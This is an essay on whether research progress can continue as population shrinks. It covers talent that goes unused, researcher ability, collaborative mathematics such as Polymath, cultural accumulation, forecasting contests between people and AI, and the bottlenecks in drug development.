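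The United Nations projected in 2024 that world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and that fertility would average about 1.8 children per woman in 2100. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation expects about 1.6. Replacing the population takes roughly 2.1. With generations 30 years apart, the population would eventually shrink by about 0.5 percent a year if fertility stayed at 1.8, and by 0.9 percent if it stayed at 1.6. If technology were still growing by 1 percent a year when the decline began, and the share of researchers stayed the same, the ceiling on technology would be 1.9 times its level at that time with fertility of 1.8, and 1.6 times with fertility of 1.6.

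Jones's argument is sound if fertility stays below replacement for centuries, and nobody can know whether it will. Groups that have many children could come to make up more of the population, or governments could find policies that raise fertility. But the argument makes it a real possibility that progress will plateau without new kinds of mind, even if there is no physical limit on technology or fixed limit to human understanding. The plateau would lie well beyond 2100, though a marked slowdown could come much sooner.

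### Talent that goes unused

The number of researchers can keep growing long after the population stops, because so few people do research. UNESCO's 2021 *Science Report* counted just under 9 million full-time researchers in 2018, or about one person in 900. In South Korea, about one person in 125 was a researcher.

By Bloom and colleagues' figures, the United States has had to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. Each doubling of effective research effort from unused talent would therefore sustain growth at the past rate for about 13 years. If every country had South Korea's share of researchers, the world would have about seven times as many, enough to sustain that growth for about 36 years.

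China and India would provide part of this. According to UNESCO, the United States had about 4,400 researchers per million people around 2018, China 1,300 and India 250. If both countries reached the American level, the world's total would roughly double, which would allow about 14 more years of growth. China has already used some of its potential, since it has more researchers than the United States, and its population has been falling since 2022, while India has used almost none of its potential.

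Rich countries waste talent too. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019) linked patents to tax records to study inventors' childhoods. Children whose parents were in the top 1 percent of incomes were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-average incomes. Differences in mathematics scores at about age eight explained less than a third of the gap between richer and poorer children. Children who grew up near inventors were also more likely to become inventors, and they tended to patent in the same technologies as the inventors around them. Bell and colleagues calculated that America would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from well-off families. An increase of that size would be worth 26 years of growth in the supply of researchers.

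The fourfold figure is best read as an upper limit. Reaching it would require every difference between the groups to disappear, including differences in early schooling and in what people want to do, and each new inventor to contribute as much as the existing ones. Still, the evidence on neighbourhoods makes it likely that many capable children never consider inventing as a career.

Agarwal and Gaulé (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, between 1981 and 2000. Contestants from low-income countries later wrote 34 percent fewer mathematics papers than contestants from rich countries with the same scores, and their work received 56 percent fewer citations. If contestants from poorer countries had been as productive as the others, the whole group would have written about 10 percent more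 papers and received about 17 percent more citations. Gains of that size across all research would delay the slowdown by only two or three years. The study has little bearing on how many equally gifted children are never found, because Olympiad contestants are a tiny group that someone had already found and trained.

It might also be possible to get more from existing researchers. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, estimated what American universities lose because money and time don't go to the professors who would use them best. A count of papers is a poor measure of knowledge, so they used a survey that asked professors at about 150 institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. The median professor would pay 10 cents for an extra dollar of research funding, and $68 to avoid an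 hour of administration. Bertolotti and colleagues infer productivity from these answers, because a professor who would pay more than colleagues in similar circumstances presumably expects to get more research out of the extra money or time.

Bertolotti and colleagues find that more productive professors already get more resources, but that the best allocation of the same total could raise scientific output by about 160 percent. To get the same increase without changing the allocation, universities would need about 40 percent more funding. In the terms used here, 40 percent more effort is worth about 6 years, while 2.6 times the output is worth about 18. They consider these results plausible upper bounds. Researchers were answering questions about hypothetical choices, and confident ones may overrate themselves. Funding agencies can't see productivity directly, so they could not simply adopt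 the best allocation. Universities do only a small part of American research, so the gain for the country would be smaller.

| Change | Research effort or output multiplied by | Years of growth |
|---|---|---|
| All countries reach South Korea's share of researchers | 7 | 36 |
| China and India reach the American share (included above) | 2.1 | 14 |
| All groups of Americans invent at the rate of well-off white men | 4 | 26 |
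| Olympiad contestants from poorer countries catch up | 1.1 to 1.17 | 2 to 3 |
| Academic funding and time go where they yield most | 1.4 to 2.6 | 6 to 18 |

The gains overlap, and some of the estimates apply only to the United States or only to universities. Even if we extend the estimates to all research and add them up as though the gains were independent, the total is little more than 80 years. A more realistic total might be 30 to 50 years. That is enough to undermine the claim that humanity is close to the limit of what its existing minds can do. But each gain can happen only once, like the additional schooling that Jones considered. Once every capable person who wants to do research is doing it, growth again depends on population.

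### Are there too few researchers or too few able ones?

These calculations assume that new researchers are as productive as existing ones. If the most able people go into research first, expanding the workforce brings in less able people, and output per researcher falls even if ideas are no harder to find. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that this explains a substantial part of the fall in research productivity.

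They infer ability from pay. First they use a survey of American graduates to identify researchers, meaning scientists and engineers whose main activity is research or development. They then use census data to extend the numbers back to 1960. Between 1960 and 2017, researchers' share of the labour force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. Graduates' share rose much more, from 10 to 37 percent, so a smaller proportion of graduates now does research.

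Next they look at people who change jobs, assuming that these people are closest to the borderline between research and other work. Researchers who later left research had earned about 8 percent less than those who stayed. Graduates who moved into research had earned nearly 20 percent more than those who remained in other jobs. People near the borderline therefore seem less able than the typical researcher but more able than the typical graduate in other jobs.

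Finally, Ekerdt and Wu use the spread of graduates' pay, which has grown a good deal since 1960. When more than a third of people go to college, rather than only the most able tenth, graduates differ more in ability and the gap between high and low earners widens. Ekerdt and Wu build a model in which people choose whether to go to college and whether to do research, and look for the distribution of ability that best reproduces these patterns.

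Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. Almost all of the fall comes from the expansion of college. Research now takes a smaller share of graduates, and this selection slightly raised average ability. A version of the estimate that runs to 2021 puts the fall at 53 percent (Ekerdt and Wu 2026).

If the average ability of researchers halved while their share of the labour force more than doubled, research ability per member of the labour force would have risen by only about a fifth. Nearly all the increase in effective research since 1960 would then have come from growth in the labour force. Sending still more people to college would mostly add weaker researchers, but persuading graduates to go into research at the 1960 rate would raise the number of researchers by about half with little loss of ability. That would be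 worth about 8 years.

The estimate also changes β. Ekerdt and Wu use growth rates of 1.5 percent a year for technology and 2.6 percent for the number of researchers, which give a β of about 1.7 if researchers' ability is constant. They estimate that ability fell by about 1.2 percent a year, so effective research grew by only 1.4 percent a year and β is about 0.9. With this lower β, if the population grows by 1 percent a year, income per person grows by 1.08 percent a year in the long run instead of 0.58 percent.

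This near-doubling depends on diminishing returns being mild to begin with. Jones's β of 3 comes from research spending, which grew faster than the number of researchers. Subtracting 1.2 percentage points from the annual growth of research effort lowers β only to about 2.5 and raises long-run growth from 0.33 to 0.4 percent. The headcount is also uncertain, since Ekerdt and Wu elsewhere describe a sixfold rise in researchers since 1960, which implies growth of 3.1 percent a year. With that growth rate, the correction lowers β from 2.1 to 1.3 and raises long-run growth from about 0.5 to 0.8 percent.

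Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by graduates' pay, but this doesn't fully adjust for researchers' ability. As weaker students went to college, the average ability of graduates fell, and their average pay reflected that. Dividing spending by that average therefore gives a figure closer to a headcount than to a measure of ability.

The estimate's main weakness is that it attributes the whole increase in the spread of graduates' pay to ability. Pay can also become more unequal because employers reward the same differences in skill more than they used to. If that accounts for part of the increase, ability has fallen by less than half. The model also assumes that the distribution of ability in the population never changes, which leaves out any benefit from better schools or healthier childhoods.

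Test scores give some independent support. Ekerdt and Wu compare two groups of young Americans, first surveyed in 1979 and 1997, who had taken the same military aptitude test. Those who became scientists and engineers in the later group had lower and more varied scores than their counterparts in the earlier group, while the scores of other workers hardly changed. Akcigit, Pearce and Prato found that the average IQ of new PhD students in Denmark dropped substantially when the government expanded PhD places from 2002.

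The patent evidence is harder to interpret. Ekerdt and Wu find that inventors who first patented in the 2010s received about 43 percent fewer citations than those who first patented in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of each patent. They acknowledge that newer inventors may be just as able but have more to learn before they can contribute. In that case the decline would be permanent, and it would support the view that ideas are getting harder to find.

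A decline in researchers' average ability therefore probably explains part of the fall in research productivity, but the evidence that average ability fell is much stronger than the evidence that it fell by half.

Researchers differ greatly in productivity. Agarwal and Gaulé found that each extra point at the Olympiad, out of 42, was associated with 2.6 percent more mathematics papers and 4.5 percent more citations later in life. A ten-point lead at about age 18 predicts around 30 percent more papers and 55 percent more citations. Bertolotti and colleagues estimate that a professor at the 90th percentile in a broad field is about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th, and that the ratio is about 29 in narrower fields, with further adjustments.

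These ratios don't measure inborn ability. Bertolotti and colleagues can't separate a professor's talent from advantages built up over a career, such as a good laboratory and experienced colleagues. Training also has a large effect. Angrist, Diederichs and Ellison (2026), in *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?*, found that economists with PhDs from the top eight American departments produced 60 to 75 percent more impact-adjusted publications than comparable graduates of other American departments. That gap is larger than the difference in papers associated with ten points at the Olympiad, although the fields and measures are not strictly comparable.

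In Ekerdt and Wu's model, one researcher of twice the ability does the work of two. Their data do not test whether the most able people solve problems that any number of others could not. If the model is right, a lower β makes a shrinking population less damaging but does not remove the ceiling on technology. If technology initially grows by 1 percent a year and the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year, the lower β raises the ceiling from 1.8 to 2.0 times the starting level.

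A shrinking population also has fewer exceptional people, unless the distribution of ability changes. If the number of researchers fell by 1 percent a year, their average ability would have to double every 70 years to offset the decline. To also keep technology growing by 1 percent a year, with β at 3, their average ability would have to double about every 17 years. Better selection and training could achieve that for a generation or two. After that, further gains in research capacity would have to come from genetic enhancement or from AI systems that work as additional researchers.

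## The Polymath Project: what groups can do that individuals cannot

Better organisation can also raise research capacity. A fixed number of researchers would achieve more if they duplicated less of one another's work, caught errors sooner, or each handled the part of a problem they knew best. In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers began an experiment of this kind, asking the readers of his blog to solve a research problem together in the comments. In most online science projects, each volunteer did a separate small task. According to Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL*, Gowers wanted to know whether a crowd could also solve a problem that doesn't naturally split into such tasks.

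### Noughts and crosses in many dimensions

Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which is about noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) on boards with more than two dimensions. The ordinary board has 9 cells, a three-dimensional one has 27, and each further dimension triples the number. Suppose a player fills cells with crosses and tries not to complete a line of three. On the ordinary board the player can fill six cells, or two thirds of the board, if only one of the two diagonals counts as a line, as in the theorem. According to the theorem, the largest share the player can fill without completing a line shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows.

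Mathematicians had known since 1991 that the theorem was true, but the proof relied on advanced tools from other branches of mathematics. Gowers wanted an elementary proof of a special case, or an explanation of why his approach was unlikely to work. Experts thought this would be hard, but it was easier than a typical open problem in one respect, because the statement was already known to be true.

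Barany (2010), in *[B]ut this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions*, traces how the project's rules developed. Gowers proposed twelve, then expanded them to fifteen after several days of comments. One guideline discouraged comments that required going away to calculate on paper, because the point was for everyone to show their thinking. Participants didn't follow it strictly.

Gowers announced success in less than six weeks. Turning hundreds of scattered comments into a paper took about six months. The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, published the proof in 2012 under the pen name D. H. J. Polymath.

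*A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues, 2021) counted 118 people and 1,867 posts over five months. The project's own timeline lists notable contributions from 23 people in the first seven weeks. According to Scientific American, though, just six people, all professional mathematicians, did most of the work. One was Terence Tao, who like Gowers has won the Fields Medal, a top prize in mathematics.

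Gowers thought working together had helped mainly by exposing dead ends. Mathematicians can lose months on an idea that another expert would immediately recognise as hopeless. In a 1932 experiment summarised by AI Impacts, Shaw found something similar in groups of four. The groups solved simple reasoning problems much more often than individuals did. On two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and members more often rejected other people's wrong suggestions than their own.

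Occasional contributors mattered too. Gargiulo and colleagues looked for posts whose mathematical terms differed from those in earlier posts and recurred in later ones. They found that a single post by an occasional participant sometimes changed the direction of the work. They also report that the number of posts grew faster than the number of contributors, but the number of posts doesn't measure results, and the totals for whole projects don't show the same pattern. The smallest project they studied had about 18 posts per person, and the largest had about 17.

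### What later projects achieved

By 2021, 15 more projects had followed, and six of them had led to a peer-reviewed paper under the collective name. Several others stalled after promising starts. The table shows the five projects that Gargiulo and colleagues analysed.

| Project | Began | People | Posts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymath1 | February 2009 | 118 | 1,867 | An elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem |
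| Polymath4 | July 2009 | 63 | 545 | A partial result on finding primes quickly, short of the original aim |
| Polymath5 | December 2009 | 107 | 2,586 | No solution, but Tao used some of its arguments to solve the problem in 2015 |
| Polymath8 | June 2013 | 199 | 3,363 | A much smaller bound on gaps between primes |
| Polymath15 | January 2018 | 57 | 1,021 | A better upper bound on a number connected with the Riemann hypothesis |

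Polymath8 shows most clearly how group and individual work fit together. In May 2013 Yitang Zhang, who had published little in the area for over a decade, proved that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes are at most 70 million apart, the first such limit anyone had proved. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014), which the participants wrote under the shared pen name Polymath, describes what followed.

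Zhang had not tried to get the smallest possible number, so the first gains were easy. Five loosely connected groups then divided the work so that one group's improvement became the next group's input. In three months they lowered the limit to 4,680. Their first draft was 163 pages long, and nobody had needed to absorb all of it during the research.

As the project's members finished writing, James Maynard, until recently a graduate student, announced a limit of 600. He had read some of the project's posts but deliberately stayed out of it. His method was simpler and did not need the hardest part of Zhang's work or the project's. Tao had independently found a similar method. Maynard then joined the others, and they lowered the limit to 246 in about eight months.

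In this case, individuals supplied both new methods and the group worked out how far each could go. This is only one example, and Polymath1 did find a new proof collectively. But the example fits Tao's view, reported in Scientific American, that famous conjectures may suit the format less well because experts already know which approaches fail. If so, pooling helps least with the problems that have gone unsolved longest.

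The format also compares less well with individual work when the problems are easier. Tao ran "mini-polymaths" on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) reports that 27 people solved one of these problems in 74 minutes. At the Olympiad, teenagers working alone have four and a half hours for three problems, or 90 minutes per problem. *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, by Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, found that a smaller core of people did most of the posting on the harder research problems than on the Olympiad problems.

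### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world's highest-rated chess player, played an online game against a team of more than 50,000 people. The team chose each move by vote, after reading recommendations from four young experts. Kasparov won in 62 moves over four months.

The game was closer than the result suggests. On move 10 the team played a new idea from Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser, that left the outcome uncertain. Krush kept a shared tree of analysis that collected suggestions and refutations from the team's forum, so people spent less time repeating one another's work. The team followed her advice on every move from the 10th to the 50th, and later computer analysis showed that the game was still a draw with best play at move 50. On move 54 the team followed Krush into a losing line, although another adviser, Étienne Bacrot, had recommended a move that would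 have held the draw.

Somebody in the pool therefore had the right answer, but the voters failed to recognise it. The game is also a poor test of one mind against many, because Kasparov had advantages including two assistants and access to the team's public discussion. Still, 50,000 people together did not play better than Kasparov. Good organisation brought them close, whereas Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a team of internet voters in 1996.

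A proof is easier to judge than a chess move, because anyone with enough training and patience can check it. But in the Polymath projects, human moderators had to review and combine the contributions, which limited how large a project could grow. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that removed this limit by having participants submit proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them.

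Participants in the project took 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as x∘y = y∘x, and asked for every pair whether the first law implies the second. They answered all of these roughly 22 million questions between September 2024 and April 2025, most of them with standard logic and automated provers. About 8.2 million of the implications were true, and only 10,657 of those needed a direct proof, because the rest followed from others. Perhaps two dozen of the false ones needed delicate individual constructions, and the hardest took several months.

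Automatic checking lets strangers pool their work without having to trust one another. But the organisers had chosen a problem that suited this approach, since it split into millions of separate questions. Gowers had set out to test collaboration on a problem that does not split up in this way.

### Is there a general intelligence of groups?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a general intelligence factor. In 2010, Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues reported in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* that groups show the same pattern. They tested 699 people in groups of two to five on tasks including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation.

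In the first of two studies, with 40 groups of three, one factor accounted for 43 percent of the variation in scores. It also predicted how well the groups then played draughts against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52. In the second study, with 152 groups, the factor correlated more weakly with performance on a design task, at 0.28. Most strikingly, the members' own intelligence seemed to matter little.

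| Feature of the group | Correlation with the collective factor |
|---|---|
| Members' average intelligence | 0.15 |
| Intelligence of the highest-scoring member | 0.19 |
| Share of women | 0.23 |
| Members' skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes | 0.26 |
| Unequal turns in conversation | −0.41 |

A correlation of 0.15 means that average intelligence accounted for only about 2 percent of the differences between groups. This may be partly because, when people are assigned at random to groups of four, the group averages are spread only half as widely as individual scores, so differences in average ability have a smaller effect on the results.

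Later work disputed both main findings. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-analysed the published data in 2017 and found little support for a single general factor. That year Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta also reported three studies with 312 people, in which individual IQ accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups. They found no detectable effect of turn-taking or the number of women. But in 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues pooled 22 studies with 1,356 groups and again found a general factor. The way a group worked together again predicted this factor better than members' individual skill.

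The disagreement is partly about how to measure a group's ability, and several of the researchers who wrote the pooled analysis were defending their own earlier finding. It seems safe to conclude that members' ability and the way they work together both matter, but not that good teamwork can replace ability. The tasks took minutes or hours and required no special knowledge, so they are weak evidence about research.

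### Knowledge that builds up over generations

The strongest evidence for the power of pooling knowledge covers much longer periods. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their dominance more to accumulated culture than to individual cleverness. One of his examples is the expedition of Burke and Wills, who died in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate the spores of a local fern without the preparation that removes the poison, while Aboriginal people around them lived on the same food. Generations had refined the method, so no individual had to work out all of it.

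Henrich also cites tests in which children aged about two and a half did no better than chimpanzees at problems about space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning from others. This complicates the comparison between humans and chimpanzees often made by people who expect superintelligence, because much of the gap may come from what humans learn from one another. But the ability to learn so well from others is a feature of individual brains, so better brains could still explain the gap.

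In 2004 Henrich published a model of how the size of a group affects its skills. Everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better. The average skill of the group then changes in each generation by

−a + b × (0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners, a is how much a typical copy falls short, and b is how much copies vary. If a is 5 and b is 1, a group of about 83 people holds its skill steady. A group of 40 gradually loses skill, and a group of 200 gains it. Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians stopped making bone tools, though critics reply that they may simply have found the tools no longer worth making.

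Because Henrich's model is logarithmic, growing from 200 people to 400 adds as much as growing from 4 billion to 8 billion. In Kremer's model, by contrast, twice as many people make twice as many inventions. If Henrich's formula is closer to the truth for modern research, population growth helps less than Kremer supposed, and population decline does less harm.

Laboratory studies support the general idea on a small scale. Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2 to 16 people play a computer game in which they made virtual arrowheads and fishing nets. Larger groups lost less knowledge and improved their designs more often. Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues had people learn image editing from either one or five members of the previous "generation". After ten generations, the least skilled person with five teachers outperformed the most skilled person with one. But Derex and Robert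 Boyd later found that partly connected groups produced more complex solutions than fully connected ones, because people who can all see one another's work tend to settle on the same approach too early.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, extend this history to machines. They argue that each earlier "intelligence explosion" created a new social unit of thought rather than upgrading individual brains. Language let knowledge accumulate, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do what no member fully understood. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. Evans and colleagues expect the next explosion to come from societies of people and AI agents, and think the idea of a single self-improving mind is almost certainly wrong.

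History supports Evans and colleagues for the past 20,000 years, when, as Vinding notes, tools and institutions improved while brains did not grow. Their argument fits the earlier record less well. One of their examples is that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, but the research they cite links larger groups to larger brains, so individual brains changed too. Past social transitions also do not rule out a single powerful machine, because evolution could not have built one. A society of billions of AI agents would still add an enormous number of machine minds, so the argument bears on what form those minds would take, not on whether progress needs them.

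### The burden of knowledge

Accumulated knowledge creates work for new researchers, who have to learn some of it before adding to it. Benjamin Jones (a different economist from the Jones of the growth formula) studied this in his 2009 paper *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*. In American patent records from the last quarter of the twentieth century, the age at which inventors first patented rose by about 0.6 years per decade. Inventors became about 6 percent less likely per decade to switch fields, and team size grew by about 17 percent per decade.

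At that rate, the age of first invention would take 500 years to rise by 30 years, so the burden will not stop human research soon. The growth of teams has a larger effect. If a patent takes 17 percent more people each decade and is worth no more than before, output per inventor falls by about 1.6 percent a year. That would account for roughly a third of the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found for the American economy. This is probably an overestimate, since papers and patents by teams receive more citations than those by individuals.

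Better minds could help here in a way that more people could not. One mind that had mastered two fields would not need the explanations that two specialists have to give each other. Copies of a trained AI system would also skip the years of learning that every human researcher needs.

Large teams may also do a different kind of work from small ones. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans, who also co-wrote the 2026 article on intelligence explosions, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They classed a work as disruptive if later authors cited it without also citing the work it built on. The larger the team, the less disruptive its work tended to be, and most of this difference remained when they compared the same people in teams of different sizes.

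Changes in citation habits can look like changes in originality on this measure, because a paper with more references is more likely to have one of them cited alongside it. But the pattern matches Polymath8, where small-scale work produced the new methods and a large group developed them. The pattern suggests that merging researchers into ever larger teams would be a poor way to organise science, even if each team were efficient.

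### Pools of people and pools of machines

Forecasting contests can directly compare the pooled forecasts of people with those of machines. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has teams of professional forecasters and AI bots estimate the probabilities of the same events. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

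The professionals were stronger individually. Four of them ranked above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places. Since the teams finished level, the bots may have gained more from pooling, although scores varied so much between questions that luck could also explain the result. Choosing the right members mattered a great deal, because a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals. Adding weaker forecasters made the pool worse, much as weaker players' votes could outweigh good advice in the game against Kasparov.

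Other comparisons also put machines at about the level of the best people. In September 2026 AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July about a separate test. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that some of the best systems combine models from different companies and have them debate the answer.

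Machines can do this far more cheaply. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a team of top human forecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question. The article also notes that, about a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. Forecasts are also unusually easy to pool because averaging them cancels out individual errors, which doesn't work for failed proofs.

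### How much time better organisation could buy

Open collaboration has not become the normal way to do mathematics. Aniket Kittur, who studied Polymath1, told Inverse's *Dream Teams* that its success was "a bit of a perfect storm". One obstacle is that hiring and tenure committees might give young mathematicians little recognition for such work, as Maynard and another participant, Pace Nielsen, warned in Polymath's account. Polymath8 also displaced some other research, since Tao shelved another project as it took up more of his time.

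The most that better coordination could add depends on how much work researchers now duplicate. American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. If λ is one half, duplication has reduced the effect of that rise to 4.8-fold. Perfect coordination would multiply effective effort by another 4.8. Getting the same gain by hiring would take another 23-fold increase in researchers. If research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant, as Bloom and colleagues' figures imply, that increase would sustain growth for about 59 years. If λ is three quarters, there is less duplication to remove, and the gain would sustain growth for about 20 years.

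Neither Polymath nor the large-team studies provide evidence that perfect coordination is possible. If better tools and incentives closed a third of the gap between λ and 1, the gain would equal about 7 to 20 years of steady growth. Much of this gain would overlap with the gains from directing research money and time to the people who would use them best.

Better organisation could hold off a true plateau for longer, because it would only have to make up for a shrinking workforce. If λ is one half and the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year, perfect coordination could keep their combined effect at or above today's level for about 160 years, and closing a third of the gap could do so for about 80. Growth would still slow, as it does with any constant research effort. After that period, the remaining researchers would achieve less each year than today's do, and technology would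 approach a ceiling unless organisation kept improving or research effort came from another source.

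## Drug development: a field limited by more than thinking

More minds help most in fields held back by a shortage of thinking. Drug developers also need cells, animals, patients and a regulator's permission, and faster thinking does not speed up most of these. People who doubt that superintelligence would bring rapid progress therefore often use medicine as their example.

### From target to approval

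A drug project usually starts with a target, such as a protein that contributes to a disease. Researchers look for a molecule that acts on the target and test it in cells and animals. Phase 1 trials check its safety in a few dozen people, phase 2 trials look for signs that it works, and phase 3 trials test it in hundreds or thousands of patients. In the United States, the company then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval.

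*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimated the length, cost and success rate of each stage from data for 2000 to 2018. It gives no separate figure for finding the target. Costs are per drug, in 2018 dollars.

| Stage | Months until the next stage | Cost | Share that pass | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
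| Laboratory and animals | 31 | $12 million | 68% | Designing molecules (thinking), then testing them in cells and animals (waiting) |
| Phase 1 | 17 | $7 million | 60% | Recruiting volunteers and watching for side effects (waiting) |
| Phase 2 | 27 | $21 million | 36% | Recruiting patients and seeing whether they improve (waiting) |
| Phase 3 | 26 | $89 million | 66% | The same with more patients (waiting) |
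| FDA review | 16 | $3 million | 88% | Officials studying the evidence (thinking, but not by the company) |

The stages add up to 117 months, or just under ten years. A drug that enters phase 1 has a 12.5 percent chance of approval. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* gives a similar figure, about 12 percent, and reports that it has changed little in decades.

Trials have since become slower. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), clinical development took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024, and the time needed to enrol patients rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps between one trial and the next grew by three months. Those gaps arise because companies take time to decide whether to continue and to prepare the next trial, not because of patients'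 biology.

Estimates of the total cost of developing a drug differ widely. Sertkaya and colleagues put it at $173 million for a successful drug, including trials after approval. Adding the cost of failures raises the estimate to $516 million, and adding the return that investors could have earned elsewhere raises it to $879 million. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* puts the 2025 cost at $2.67 billion per drug for 20 large companies. Much of the difference comes from method, since Sertkaya and colleagues started from the price of treating each trial patient, while Deloitte started from companies' total research spending.

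### A hundredfold fall in new drugs per dollar

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new FDA-approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell roughly a hundredfold, halving about every nine years. Jack Scannell and colleagues named the trend "Eroom's law" in 2012, because it is Moore's law backwards. Over the same decades many research tools became far cheaper, and the cost of reading DNA fell even faster than the cost of computing.

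In 2012 Scannell and colleagues suggested four main causes of the decline in drug research efficiency. New drugs have to improve on a growing stock of effective older ones, which are often cheap. Regulators have become more cautious. Companies added staff and spending without much regard to the return. They also relied too heavily on testing huge numbers of molecules against single targets. Greater intelligence might help companies improve on existing drugs and find better research methods, but it would not by itself make regulators less cautious.

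The fall seems to have stopped, though it has not clearly reversed. The FDA approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, compared with an average of 38 a year since 2007. Deloitte estimates that large companies' expected return on research rose from 4.3 percent in 2023 to 7.0 percent in 2025, but the 2025 figure would have been 2.9 percent without the new obesity and diabetes drugs. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), which analysed the 200 largest companies and more than 80,000 trials, also found that efficiency had recently stabilised, but estimates that a novel drug still costs more than $3.5 billion.

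### How much time faster thinking can save

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with three years spent thinking and seven spent waiting. If machines think s times as fast as people, the total is 7 + 3/s years. At ten times human speed, the drug takes 7.3 years. Even infinitely fast thought leaves the seven years of waiting, so development can be at most 10/7, or about 1.43, times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a faster processor helps when part of a program can't use it.

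The example is close to the real figures. If the laboratory and animal stage consisted entirely of thinking, eliminating it would cut the 117 months to 86. The saving would be smaller because work with animals and cells takes up much of that stage. But faster thinking could also shorten the FDA's review and the gaps between trials, if the people in charge let machines do more of the work.

But this limit applies to the time each drug takes, and companies can develop many drugs at once. Better judgement could also make more of them succeed. The next table uses Sertkaya and colleagues' figures to compare faster thinking with better choices. On those figures, companies spend about $454 million for each approved drug, not counting trials after approval. Only $132 million of this goes on the drug that succeeds.

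| Change | Years to approval | Approved drugs per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 1 |
| The laboratory and animal stage takes no time or money | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Equally accurate predictions replace that stage and phase 2 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Twice as many drugs pass phase 2 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| Twice as many pass phase 2, and phase 3 costs a quarter as much | 9.8 or less | 2.4 |
| Every drug passes every stage | 9.8 | 3.4 |
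| Every drug passes, and phase 3 costs a quarter as much | 9.8 or less | 7.0 |

Phase 3 trials could be much cheaper because the number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect. A drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. If only half of patients respond to a drug and developers can identify them beforehand, testing it only on them doubles the average effect and gives the same saving.

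In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) explain why better choices can matter more than speed. Researchers first test molecules on a stand-in for the patient, such as a cell culture or a mouse. Scannell and Bosley calculate that raising the correlation between results in the stand-in and results in people by just 0.1 can help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many molecules.

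A simplified example gives a similar result. Suppose a company tests 1,000 molecules whose merits follow a bell curve, and picks the one with the highest score. That score will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. If scores correlate with true merit at 0.5, the chosen molecule's true merit will be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average. Testing 10,000 molecules raises this to 1.9, and so does raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6. This may be why cheap research tools did so little to stop Eroom's law. They let companies test more molecules, but the tests did not get better at predicting what would happen in patients.

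Some AI companies now try to predict the results of trials. BioinvestGPT, a Danish start-up, gave the news agency Reuters forecasts for several prominent trials in July 2026, and KSL reports that five of the first six were right. Coin tosses would do at least that well 11 percent of the time, so the record is promising but weak evidence. The one it got wrong was a forecast that a heart drug, pelacarsen, would succeed. The company later said that it had misunderstood the mechanism and had not allowed for inherited differences in the size of the particle that the drug acts on.

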